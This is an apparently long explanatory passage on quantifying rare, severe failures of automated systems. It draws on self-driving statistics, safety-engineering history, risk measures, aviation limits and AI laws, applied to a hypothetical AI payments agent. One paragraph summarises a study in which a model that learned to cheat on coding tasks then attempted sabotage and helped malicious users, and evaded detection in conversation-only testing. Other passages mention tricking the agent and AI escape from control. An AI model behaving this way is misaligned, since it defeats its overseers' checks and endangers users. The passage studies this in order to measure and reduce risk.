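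∫ p(1 − p)ᵗ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ᵗ dp = 1/(t + 2)

This result is a form of Laplace's rule of succession. It gives a failure probability of one half before any tests and one in 1,000 after 998 tests without a failure.

Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, use this estimate to calculate risk for self-driving cars. They credit the basic method to Gardiner. An analyst lists critical scenarios and estimates the risk as

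risk = Σ [1/(2 + tₑ)] × λₑ × εₑ

where tₑ is the number of clean tests of scenario e, λₑ is how often the scenario occurs, and εₑ is the severity of a failure in it. Suppose a tyre bursts on one trip in 100,000, a car has handled 998 simulated bursts safely, and a failure would cost $5 million. The burst then adds 0.001 × 0.00001 × $5 million = $0.05 to the expected loss per trip.

The formula combines probability and severity even when nobody has seen a failure. But if a $1 billion failure could happen on any use, and 10,000 tests were clean, it gives

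$1 billion / 10,002 ≈ $100,000 per use

Any system with 10,000 clean tests and that severity gets the same figure, whether it is a careful agent with several safeguards or a careless one with none. The numerator of 1 comes entirely from the prior. Other starting beliefs give very different results from the same tests:

| Belief before testing | Probability after 10,000 clean tests | Expected loss per use |
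|---|---|---|
| Every value of p is equally likely | 1 in 10,002 | About $100,000 |
| A 50% chance that the failure is impossible, otherwise as above | About 1 in 100 million | About $10 |
| About 1 in 10 million, held as firmly as if 10 million clean tests supported it | About 1 in 10 million | $99.90 |

In the last row, the tests lower the estimate from $100.00 to $99.90. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives a similar example. To conclude from only a thousand hours of testing that a system has an even chance of running a million hours without failure, engineers essentially have to believe it before they start. The second row uses an idea from their 2011 article, that evidence of good design may support the belief that a program has no flaw of a certain kind. That belief can lower the estimate more than any practical number of tests, so it needs its own evidence.

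Like the Good–Turing estimate, Laplace's rule gives results that depend on how analysts divide up failures. It assigns each unseen outcome a probability of 1/(n + k), where n is the number of tests and k is the number of possible outcomes. After 10,000 successful tests, if an analyst lists only one kind of failure, k is 2 and the estimated probability of failure is one in 10,002. If the analyst lists 99 kinds of failure instead, k is 100 and their total probability is 99/10,100, or about 1%. If each failure causes a $1 billion loss, the expected loss rises from about $100,000 to $9.8 million per use, although the system and its tests are the same.

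A Bayesian calculation can also show how long a clean record is likely to continue. With the prior that Littlewood and Strigini use to represent complete ignorance, a system that has run for time t₀ without failure has a chance of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for a further time t without failure. It therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again. After 10,000 clean tests, the chance of getting through 10 million real uses without failure is only 0.1%. That pessimism also comes from the prior, but the calculation is a useful warning that, without other evidence, a clean record gives a developer little assurance about a deployment a thousand times longer than the tests.

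### What self-driving cars can prove

Self-driving cars are a useful case because companies count their miles and classify their crashes by severity. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far such cars would have to drive to show they were as safe as people. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years. Injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars were as safe in that respect.

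Measuring the death rate of self-driving cars takes much more driving than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate the rate within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths. That would take 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as safe as human drivers, and 44 billion if they were five times safer, because deaths would be rarer. By the end of 2015, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

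Google's project became the robotaxi company Waymo, and by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with an estimate for human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. Its published percentages imply roughly these numbers of crashes:

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
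| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The first two rows contain enough crashes to estimate the reductions fairly precisely. The third estimate is less precise because it rests on only three crashes, a count that an average of anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 could plausibly produce. If we treat the human figure as exact, the reduction lies between about 85% and 99%. This is strong evidence of a reduction in serious crashes, but a poor measure of its size. The count could also rise, because Waymo classifies a crash as "unknown" for this comparison until it obtains the police report.

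Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone. Its total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths, and it is based on a national benchmark. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, and it advises against comparing its cars with a national average because crash rates vary so much between places. At the 2015 national rate of 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles, cited in testimony published by RAND, about three deaths would be expected over Waymo's distance, which is so few that a comparison could easily mislead.

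The comparison also leaves out motorways, and the cities involved get little snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo also combines results from many versions of its software, which it defends as normal practice in vehicle safety research. This is reasonable for judging the service so far, but using the combined results to estimate the next version's risk also requires assuming that the update won't introduce a severe flaw.

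An invented example shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose a faulty update to the fleet causes 500 serious crashes in one day, and this happens once every billion miles on average. Such days would add an average of 0.5 serious crashes per million miles, more than twice the human rate of 0.21. Yet the first 271.3 million miles would have a 76% chance of including no such day. Waymo's results are good evidence about ordinary crashes, but they can't rule out a rare failure that affects many cars at once.

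### Whether minor failures predict severe ones

If severe failures are too rare to count, testers may hope to predict them from minor ones. In workplace safety, this idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers took this "accident triangle" to mean that reducing minor accidents would reduce major ones in proportion.

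Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, objects that nobody can check the original records and that severe injuries often have different causes from minor ones. Yorio and Moore (2018) found evidence for the triangle in safety records from more than 25,000 American mining establishments, where those with more minor incidents were more likely to have a death later. This is compatible with Manuele's objections. Poor maintenance may cause both bruises and deaths, so minor injuries can help to identify a dangerous mine without giving a reliable ratio for every kind of accident.

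The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 shows what can happen when severe accidents have different causes from minor ones. It killed 15 people and injured about 180. Operators had overfilled a distillation tower while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery had reported its lowest injury rate ever in 2004, and that managers had treated low injury rates as a sign of safety. Those rates mainly reflected accidents such as falls, and preventing falls would have lowered them without making the tower any safer.

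The payments agent could have either pattern. Small duplicate payments are a useful warning of large ones if the same flaw causes both. But flaws A and B have separate causes, so a drop in minor failures after developers fix flaw A is not evidence that flaw B is gone.

Waymo's results show that the ratio of severe crashes to all injury crashes can change when the driver changes. Among human drivers, about one injury crash in 18 involves a serious injury or death. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten severe ones, but there were three. An analyst relying on the human ratio would have overestimated severe crashes by a factor of about three. For another system, relying on the human ratio could just as easily lead to an underestimate.

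Few AI studies have directly tested the link between minor and severe faults, but one from Anthropic comes close. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, trained a model on programming tasks where it could get a high score by cheating. After learning to cheat, the model also became more likely to attempt sabotage and to cooperate with malicious users, although nobody had trained it to do either. This is evidence that a fairly minor fault and a severe one can share a cause.

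The same study shows why the minor fault is an unreliable measure. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the more serious misconduct largely disappeared. Two models could therefore cheat equally often and differ greatly in how dangerous they were. In another experiment, standard safety training made a model behave well in ordinary conversations, but the model still misbehaved when acting as an agent, so a tester who looked only at the conversations would have missed the problem.

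Before using minor failures to predict severe ones, testers should trace some of both to their causes. If the causes match, the minor failures can help predict severe ones. Otherwise, a fall in minor failures is no reason to lower the estimate for severe ones.

### Testing aimed at severe outcomes

A more direct approach is to concentrate tests where severe harm is possible. In the example with 101 flaws, this made the rare flaw much easier to find. It also supports a stronger claim when no test finds a failure.

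Suppose the payments agent can lose $10 million only on invoices above $1 million, which make up one in 1,000 of its invoices. After 30,000 clean tests on such invoices, the chance of failure on each one is below one in 10,000 by the rule of three. Averaged over all invoices, the chance is then below one in 10 million. Testing on the usual mix of invoices would take 30 million clean runs to support the same claim.

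The saving depends on the assumption that other invoices can't cause the same loss. If the agent can misread a $1,000 invoice as one for $10 million, the assumption is false, and 30,000 tests on large invoices won't reveal the error. An enforced limit that blocks large payments on small invoices would justify the assumption much better than the agent's usual behaviour.

Haensel and colleagues' formula can also help testers divide a fixed number of tests between scenarios. If each test costs the same, the estimated risk is lowest when 2 + tₑ is proportional to the square root of λₑ × εₑ. Suppose 99.9% of uses could lose at most $1,000 and the other 0.1% could lose $10 million:

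| Division of 10,000 clean tests | Routine uses | High-value uses | Estimated loss per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to real use | 9,990 | 10 | About $833 |
| By the square-root rule | About 2,400 | About 7,600 | About $1.73 |

With ten high-value tests, the formula gives a one in 12 chance of failure in that scenario. With more tests there, the estimate depends much less on the pessimistic prior and more on evidence. Haensel and colleagues also recalculate the risk as the cars move to new places, because a scenario that was rare in one city may be common in another. A company that starts using its agent for property purchases should likewise update the share of high-value payments.

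Directed testing finds more severe failures partly because testers make them more common in the tests than they are in real use, so the proportion of tests that fail is not a reach probability. Suppose security staff try to trick the agent into sending $10 million and succeed in 20 out of 400 attempts. If every real use were such an attack, this 5% success rate would mean an expected loss of $500,000 per use. If only one use in 100,000 is such an attack, the reach probability is 0.05 × 0.00001, or one in 2 million, and the expected loss is $5 per use.

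Testers have to reweight results in this way, as in importance sampling, before adding them to an estimate. They can take the share of large invoices from past records, but the share of attacks is much harder to know and may rise once criminals learn that the attack works. If it rises tenfold, so does the expected loss. Even without a believable share, the test shows that the flaw exists and needs repair, and the analyst can calculate the loss for several possible shares instead of treating 5% as the rate in real use.

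A round of directed tests that finds no failures can also give false comfort if earlier rounds led to many repairs. Developers will have removed the flaws that the testers' scenarios reveal, so any remaining flaws are more likely to appear in situations the testers haven't considered. Someone who did not help design the first tests may be more likely to think of those situations.

### When the estimate itself is wrong

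All these calculations rely on an argument about the system, such as that the tests resemble real use or that small invoices can't cause large losses. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an argument gives a very low probability, the chance that the argument is flawed may matter more than the result. They write the total probability as

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster | sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster | flawed)

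where "sound" and "flawed" describe the argument. Suppose a developer calculates a one in a billion chance of disaster per use. There is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is, the true probability is one in 10,000. Then

0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.000001

The probability of disaster per use is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the developer's figure of one in a billion. If the disaster would cost $1 billion, the expected loss rises from $1 to about $1,001 per use. Refining the developer's calculation would barely help, since even a result of one in a trillion would leave the total probability at about one in a million.

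Arguments can fail even when their mathematics is correct. Böhme describes a 2017 theft of $31 million from Ethereum, a blockchain platform. Researchers had formally verified the protocol, but the hacker exploited a flaw in the software that implemented it. Littlewood and Strigini warn more generally that a proof applies only to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, while failures happen in the real system. In the 2025 talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini discusses what regulators should do when expensive analyses used to claim that accidents are sufficiently improbable are "so often wrong".

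The 1% and the one in 10,000 are themselves guesses, and an analyst could make almost any activity look dangerous by choosing a high enough number for the flawed case. A flawed argument also doesn't make disaster likely, since a system can be safe for reasons its developers misunderstood. Analysts therefore have good reason to support both numbers with evidence where possible. To estimate the chance that a safety argument is flawed, they can look at how often similar arguments turned out to be wrong. To estimate the chance of failure if it is flawed, they can start with the failure rates of similar systems without the disputed safeguard. Leaving both numbers out amounts to assuming that the argument is certainly sound, which is harder to defend than a rough estimate.

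Clean tests can reduce the second number. Three million representative tests without a disaster would support a limit of one in a million, even if the developer's argument were wrong. With a 1% chance of a flawed argument, the second term would contribute at most about one in 100 million. A separate argument for safety can also help if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. Two independent arguments, each with a 1% chance of being flawed, would both be flawed in one case in 10,000. But if both rely on the same simulator, an error in the simulator could invalidate both.

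Estimates of severity can fail in the same way. In 1954, the American nuclear test Castle Bravo produced an explosion of about 15 megatons, roughly two and a half times what its designers expected, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. For the payments agent, the corresponding assumption might be that a $10,000 limit blocks every larger payment. If there is a 1% chance that someone has configured the limit wrongly and a mistaken payment would then cost $10 million, the average severity of a mistake is up to

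0.99 × $10,000 + 0.01 × $10 million = $109,900

That is eleven times the supposed maximum. Checking the limit is much easier than searching for a rare flaw in the agent. If engineers attempt 3,000 oversized payments, covering every route a real payment could take, and the limit blocks them all, the rule of three supports a claim that it lets through fewer than one in 1,000 such payments.

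## Reporting the estimate and setting limits by severity

People who approve a release usually see one or two numbers rather than the whole calculation behind a risk estimate, and the choice of numbers can determine whether the system looks safe. When harm is heavy-tailed, two correct summaries of the same losses can differ a hundredfold.

### One loss table, six ways to report it

Suppose a company estimates the total its payments agents could lose in a year. The figures are invented, and exactly one of the five outcomes happens each year.

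| Total loss in the year | Probability | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | $0 |
| $100,000 | 8% | $8,000 |
| $1 million | 1.5% | $15,000 |
| $10 million | 0.4% | $40,000 |
| $1 billion | 0.1% | $1,000,000 |

The expected loss is $1,063,000 a year. This is the figure to compare with the agents' benefits or the price of a repair, and analysts can add expected losses from several systems even if the systems tend to fail together. But the company doesn't lose this amount in any actual year. It loses nothing in nine years out of ten, and 94% of the expected loss comes from the last row.

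The chance of exceeding a stated loss is more useful if a single loss would be unbearable. If the company would go bankrupt at $5 million, its chance of bankruptcy is 0.4% + 0.1% = 0.5% a year. This figure counts a $10 million loss and a $1 billion loss the same, which may suit the owners but not the people who would bear the rest of the loss.

Kaplan and Garrick's curve of frequency against severity gives the chance of a loss at or above each threshold. Here the chance is 10% for losses of at least $100,000, 2% for $1 million, 0.5% for $10 million and 0.1% for $1 billion. But the curves for two systems can cross, and then the curves alone don't show which system is safer.

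Banks often report value at risk, the loss that they expect to stay within in a stated share of cases. For a confidence level c,

VaR_c = the smallest loss x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ c

where L is the total loss. (Finance texts usually write α for the level, which would clash with the tail index.) The company has a 98% chance of losing no more than $100,000 and a 99.5% chance of losing no more than $1 million, so its 99% value at risk is $1 million. Even at 99.9%, the figure is only $10 million. The $1 billion loss doesn't affect either number, and they would stay the same if it were $100 billion.

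A company can also lower its reported value at risk by splitting a deployment in two. Suppose each half has an independent 0.6% chance of losing $10 million. The 99% value at risk of each half is zero, because each has a 99.4% chance of no loss. Together they have a 1.2% chance of at least one loss, so the 99% value at risk of the whole deployment is $10 million.

Expected shortfall avoids both problems by averaging the losses in the worst cases:

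ES_c = 1/(1 − c) × ∫ VaR_u du, with u running from c to 1

For the worst 1% of years, the company counts all of the 0.1% chance of losing $1 billion, all of the 0.4% chance of losing $10 million, and enough of the next row to make up 1%:

(0.001 × $1 billion + 0.004 × $10 million + 0.005 × $1 million) / 0.01 = $104.5 million

Srivastava writes expected shortfall as the average of all losses at or above the value at risk. The two formulas agree for a smooth distribution but not for this table, where losses of at least $1 million have a 2% chance and average only $52.75 million. A report should therefore state which formula it uses. Neither formula is useful if the tail index is 1 or below, because expected shortfall is then infinite, like the mean.

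In a stress scenario, the company describes a severe but plausible event, lists its assumptions and works out the loss, without assigning the event a probability. For example, a bad update might make 1,000 copies of the agent each overpay by $20,000 an hour for 50 hours over a long weekend, for a total of $1 billion. The company then asks whether it could pay that much, or stop the agents sooner. Scenarios can also include knock-on losses. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew their cover.

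The next table repeats the calculations without the $1 billion row, moving its 0.1% to "no loss".

| Measure | All rows | Without the $1 billion row |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $1,063,000 | $63,000 |
| Chance of losing at least $5 million | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 99% value at risk | $1 million | $1 million |
| 99% expected shortfall | $104.5 million | $4.6 million |

Value at risk depends very little on the extreme row, so it is the easiest of these to estimate but a poor choice for heavy-tailed harm.

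### When to give no tail figure

Expected shortfall depends on the probability that the company knows least about. If the chance of the $1 billion loss is 0.01% instead of 0.1%, expected shortfall falls from $104.5 million to about $15 million. If the chance is 1%, expected shortfall rises to $1 billion. By the rule of three, the company would need about 3,000 years of comparable operation without such a loss to show that the chance is below 0.1%.

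Srivastava's framework, R-BED, allows value at risk and expected shortfall only "where a defensible loss distribution exists". Otherwise the company reports stress scenarios and bounds rather than inventing a tail figure. R-BED requires at least one stress scenario for every consequence classed as severe or irreversible, and for any system with authority to act at scale. A low expected loss can't replace this scenario. The company must report an upper bound on the remaining risk or state openly that nobody can estimate it, and must never treat the risk as zero by leaving it out.

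One of the bounds deals with controls that may fail together. If two controls fail with probabilities a and b, then

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(a, b)

Suppose a spending limit fails to stop one mistaken payment in 100 and a reviewer misses one in 10. If the failures are independent, one mistaken payment in 1,000 gets past both. Without evidence of independence, the company should report the upper bound of one in 100.

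Srivastava says nobody has yet tested whether R-BED leads to better decisions. The rule on tail figures still seems sound, because a reader can't tell an invented expected shortfall from a well-supported one. But the rule could give a company an excuse to withhold an embarrassing number, which is a good reason to insist on the stress scenario.

### Limits that tighten with severity

A company can decide before testing how often it would accept each size of loss. Aviation regulators have worked this way for decades. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US regulator, sorts failures of aircraft systems into classes and gives a permitted probability for each:

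| Class | Effect on passengers | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

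The probability limits fall by a factor of 100 from each class to the next. If a hazardous failure killed two people and a catastrophic one killed 200, the two limits would permit the same expected number of deaths per hour, so to that extent they follow expected loss. But under the guidance, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. This rule gives some protection if an engineer's probability estimate is wrong.

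The aircraft limits apply to each kind of failure separately. Regulators set a target of one catastrophe caused by aircraft systems in 10 million flight hours, then divided it equally among an assumed 100 kinds of catastrophic failure, which gave the limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each. A system with 10,000 kinds of catastrophic failure could meet that limit for every one and still have a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe per flight hour. For AI models, a limit on the total probability of failure in each severity class makes more sense, because nobody can list all of a model's flaws.

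The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, so aircraft makers don't have to prove these probabilities by testing alone. They can also rely on disciplined development methods, which are more rigorous for more severe failures. The FAA considers it infeasible at present to put numbers on flight crews' errors. A company puts a number on human error when it multiplies its AI agent's risk by the chance that a reviewer misses a mistake. Aircraft engineers avoid this, but the company can at least plant errors to measure how often its reviewers miss them.

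For the payments agents, the company might accept a 10% yearly chance of losing $100,000 or more, and lower the limit in proportion as the loss grows:

| Loss of at least | Limit | Estimate | Estimate divided by limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| $1 million | 1% | 2% | 2 |
| $10 million | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5 |
| $1 billion | 0.001% | 0.1% | 100 |

The agents narrowly meet the first limit and miss the others by growing margins, so the company should work on the largest losses first. The expected loss alone would not have shown this. A company that fears ruin more than a simple average implies would make the limits fall faster as severity rises.

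### Legal and company definitions of catastrophe

AI laws and company policies also single out the worst harms, but they set very different thresholds for them. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, as the first US law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting duties under the AI Act. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) are company policies.

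| Law or policy | The harm it singles out |
|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
| EU Code of Practice | Large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, with no fixed number of deaths or dollars |
| OpenAI, April 2025 version | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
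| Anthropic, July 2026 version | The most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems |

None of these definitions sets a maximum acceptable probability. California's SB 53 refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" without specifying how likely a risk must be to count as material (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), and New York's RAISE Act uses the same words (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). New York's original threshold was 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). In March 2026, the governor signed an amendment that replaced it with California's definition (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026; *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

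Both states require large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and check before release that the measures are adequate. They must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers largely decide how much risk may remain. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its framework, and up to $3 million for later ones. These fines may discourage developers from putting a numerical risk limit in the framework, since the state could then enforce it.

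The state definitions also leave out some very large losses. Ten thousand separate thefts of $1 million each would cost $10 billion, but no single incident would reach the threshold. The definitions also cover only three kinds of model conduct: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, and escape from human control. A $2 billion loss caused by a payments agent misreading an invoice would probably fall outside both laws, because the error would not count as theft.

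The EU Code asks developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words. It also asks them to set their own criteria for acceptable risk, including a safety margin, and to go ahead only if the risk meets those criteria. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model with capabilities it rates High. For capabilities rated Critical, it also requires such safeguards during development.

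Anthropic's policy has moved away from an absolute limit. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the first version aimed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level and committed the company to pause if it couldn't. The current version recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" for safety, but Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting its industry-wide recommendations alone. It promises to report regularly on the overall risk and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic wants developers to rule out harms including sabotage by an AI system that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely, but it doesn't say how large an increase counts as substantial.

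The word "catastrophic" therefore means little in a risk report that doesn't define it. A cyberattack by an AI agent that destroyed $5 billion of property would be catastrophic under the state laws, but would be far below both OpenAI's dollar threshold and the MIT survey's threshold of $100 billion.

### The argument over speculative extremes

Suppose an analyst adds another row to the company's loss table for a one-in-a-million yearly chance that the agents contribute to a global disaster costing $100 trillion. The row adds $100 million to the expected loss, about 94 times as much as all the other rows combined. If the chance is one in 100 million instead, the row adds $1 million. No feasible test could distinguish these two probabilities, so the total depends on a guess.

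Critics of expected loss object that such guesses outweigh everything anyone has measured. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of this kind lack the evidence governments should require. Critics also fear that teams will neglect common harms. With the new row's probability set at one in a million, the $100,000 losses make up less than 0.01% of the total, and a team that works through the list from largest to smallest may never reach them.

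Defenders reply that leaving the row out amounts to guessing zero, which is usually a worse guess. For the payments agent, leaving it out would have meant ignoring flaw B, which accounted for nearly all the expected loss.

The fear that common harms will be neglected is only partly justified. A $2,000 repair that prevents $8,000 of common losses a year is worth making however large the other rows are, because the case for a repair depends on how much it achieves for its cost, not on the harm's share of the total. The critics' case is stronger when the budget is fixed, because the money can then go instead to a project that is supposed to make a one in a million disaster slightly less likely. That supposed reduction is even harder to check than the one in a million estimate.

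### Weitzman and Nordhaus

Economists have worked out this disagreement most fully for climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much people should give up today to make a future generation slightly better off. The answer depends on how poor that generation might be, because an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person. Economists often assume that its value is proportional to

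C^(−η)

where C is consumption, the amount people have to live on, and η (eta) measures how strongly they dislike poverty and risk. If η is 2, the value of an extra dollar quadruples each time consumption halves.

Weitzman then argued that we have too little data to know how widely future outcomes might vary. When we allow for that ignorance, the probability of extreme poverty falls only slowly as the poverty gets worse. A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose the chance that consumption halves k times is proportional to 1/k³. Each case then adds an amount proportional to

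4ᵏ / k³

to the expected value of an extra future dollar. This is about 1,000 for ten halvings and 137 million for twenty. The terms keep growing, so their sum is infinite, and society should apparently give up almost anything today for a little more security later. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. If the probabilities fell as fast as a bell curve, the terms would soon shrink to almost nothing and the sum would be finite.

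Nobody in this example can lose more than everything they have. The infinity comes from the value of the last few dollars, so a limit on the loss in dollars wouldn't remove it. Weitzman, who did not take the infinity literally, made the answer finite by limiting how bad any outcome could be rated, and showed that the answer grows without bound as that limit is relaxed.

Nordhaus (2009) replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of probability distributions, but that the theorem holds only if the tail is sufficiently heavy and the value of consumption rises without limit as people approach having nothing. If either condition fails, the answer is finite. Nordhaus also objected that, under the same assumptions, people would pay almost any price to avoid a minute chance of extinction, for example from an asteroid, and they don't behave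 that way.

Nordhaus seems right that an infinite expected loss can't guide a decision, since every option that changes the extreme outcomes would look infinitely good or bad. But Weitzman's practical warning still holds, because someone has to choose a limit or a thinner tail to avoid the infinity, and the data can't determine that choice.

### Caps, separate limits and two totals

A severity cap is the usual way to keep extreme losses from dominating the estimate, but it can change the mean severalfold when the tail is heavy. A cap is appropriate if it matches the most that someone can lose. Suppose the company in the loss table has $50 million and would go bankrupt if it lost more. Its own expected loss is then $63,000 + 0.001 × $50 million = $113,000 a year. The other $950,000 falls on customers, creditors and the public, so a cap that is correct for the company's own accounts would make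 a regulator badly underestimate the expected loss.

Insurers make the same division, because a policy pays only up to its limit. Trout and colleagues think cover for AI agents could reach billions of dollars by 2030. For society-wide disasters, they propose separate arrangements such as a mutual insurer for AI developers, catastrophe bonds and government guarantees.

Setting a separate limit for each severity class addresses both sides' main worries. Common harms have their own limit, so a speculative disaster can't cause them to be neglected, and a good record on small losses can't make up for a high chance of a ruinous one. But separate limits can rule out a sensible trade, such as a large reduction in common injuries for a tiny increase in the chance of something worse.

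The simplest compromise is to report two totals. The company could say that it expects to lose $63,000 a year from incidents costing up to $10 million, and another $1 million a year from a possible $1 billion loss whose probability is a judgement. This takes no extra work and lets readers substitute their own probability. Reporting both totals seems the best default, with separate limits for deciding whether to release the system.

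### Judging someone else's estimate

Suppose a supplier tells a customer that its payments agents have a residual risk of $63,000 a year. These questions would show how much the figure is worth:

- What exposure does the figure cover? A yearly figure assumes a certain number of payments, and a customer who sends ten times as many may lose ten times as much.
- Where did the severities come from? If the supplier averaged the losses it saw in testing, the estimate leaves out every flaw that the tests didn't trigger. The agents' permissions are a better guide to the largest possible loss.
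- Did the supplier cap the losses, and who would bear the part above the cap?
- Which failures did the supplier treat as independent? The customer should ask for the result if all the copies fail together, and if the spending limit and the reviewer fail on the same payment.
- How much of the total comes from the largest term? If one term makes up most of it, the evidence for that term deserves the closest reading. If no term stands out, the supplier may have left out the extremes.
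- What would change the decision? If the customer would accept an expected loss of up to $200,000 a year, there is room for another $137,000. A possible $1 billion loss would use that up at a probability of about one in 7,300 a year. The customer then doesn't need an exact probability, only enough evidence to judge whether it is above or below one in 7,300.
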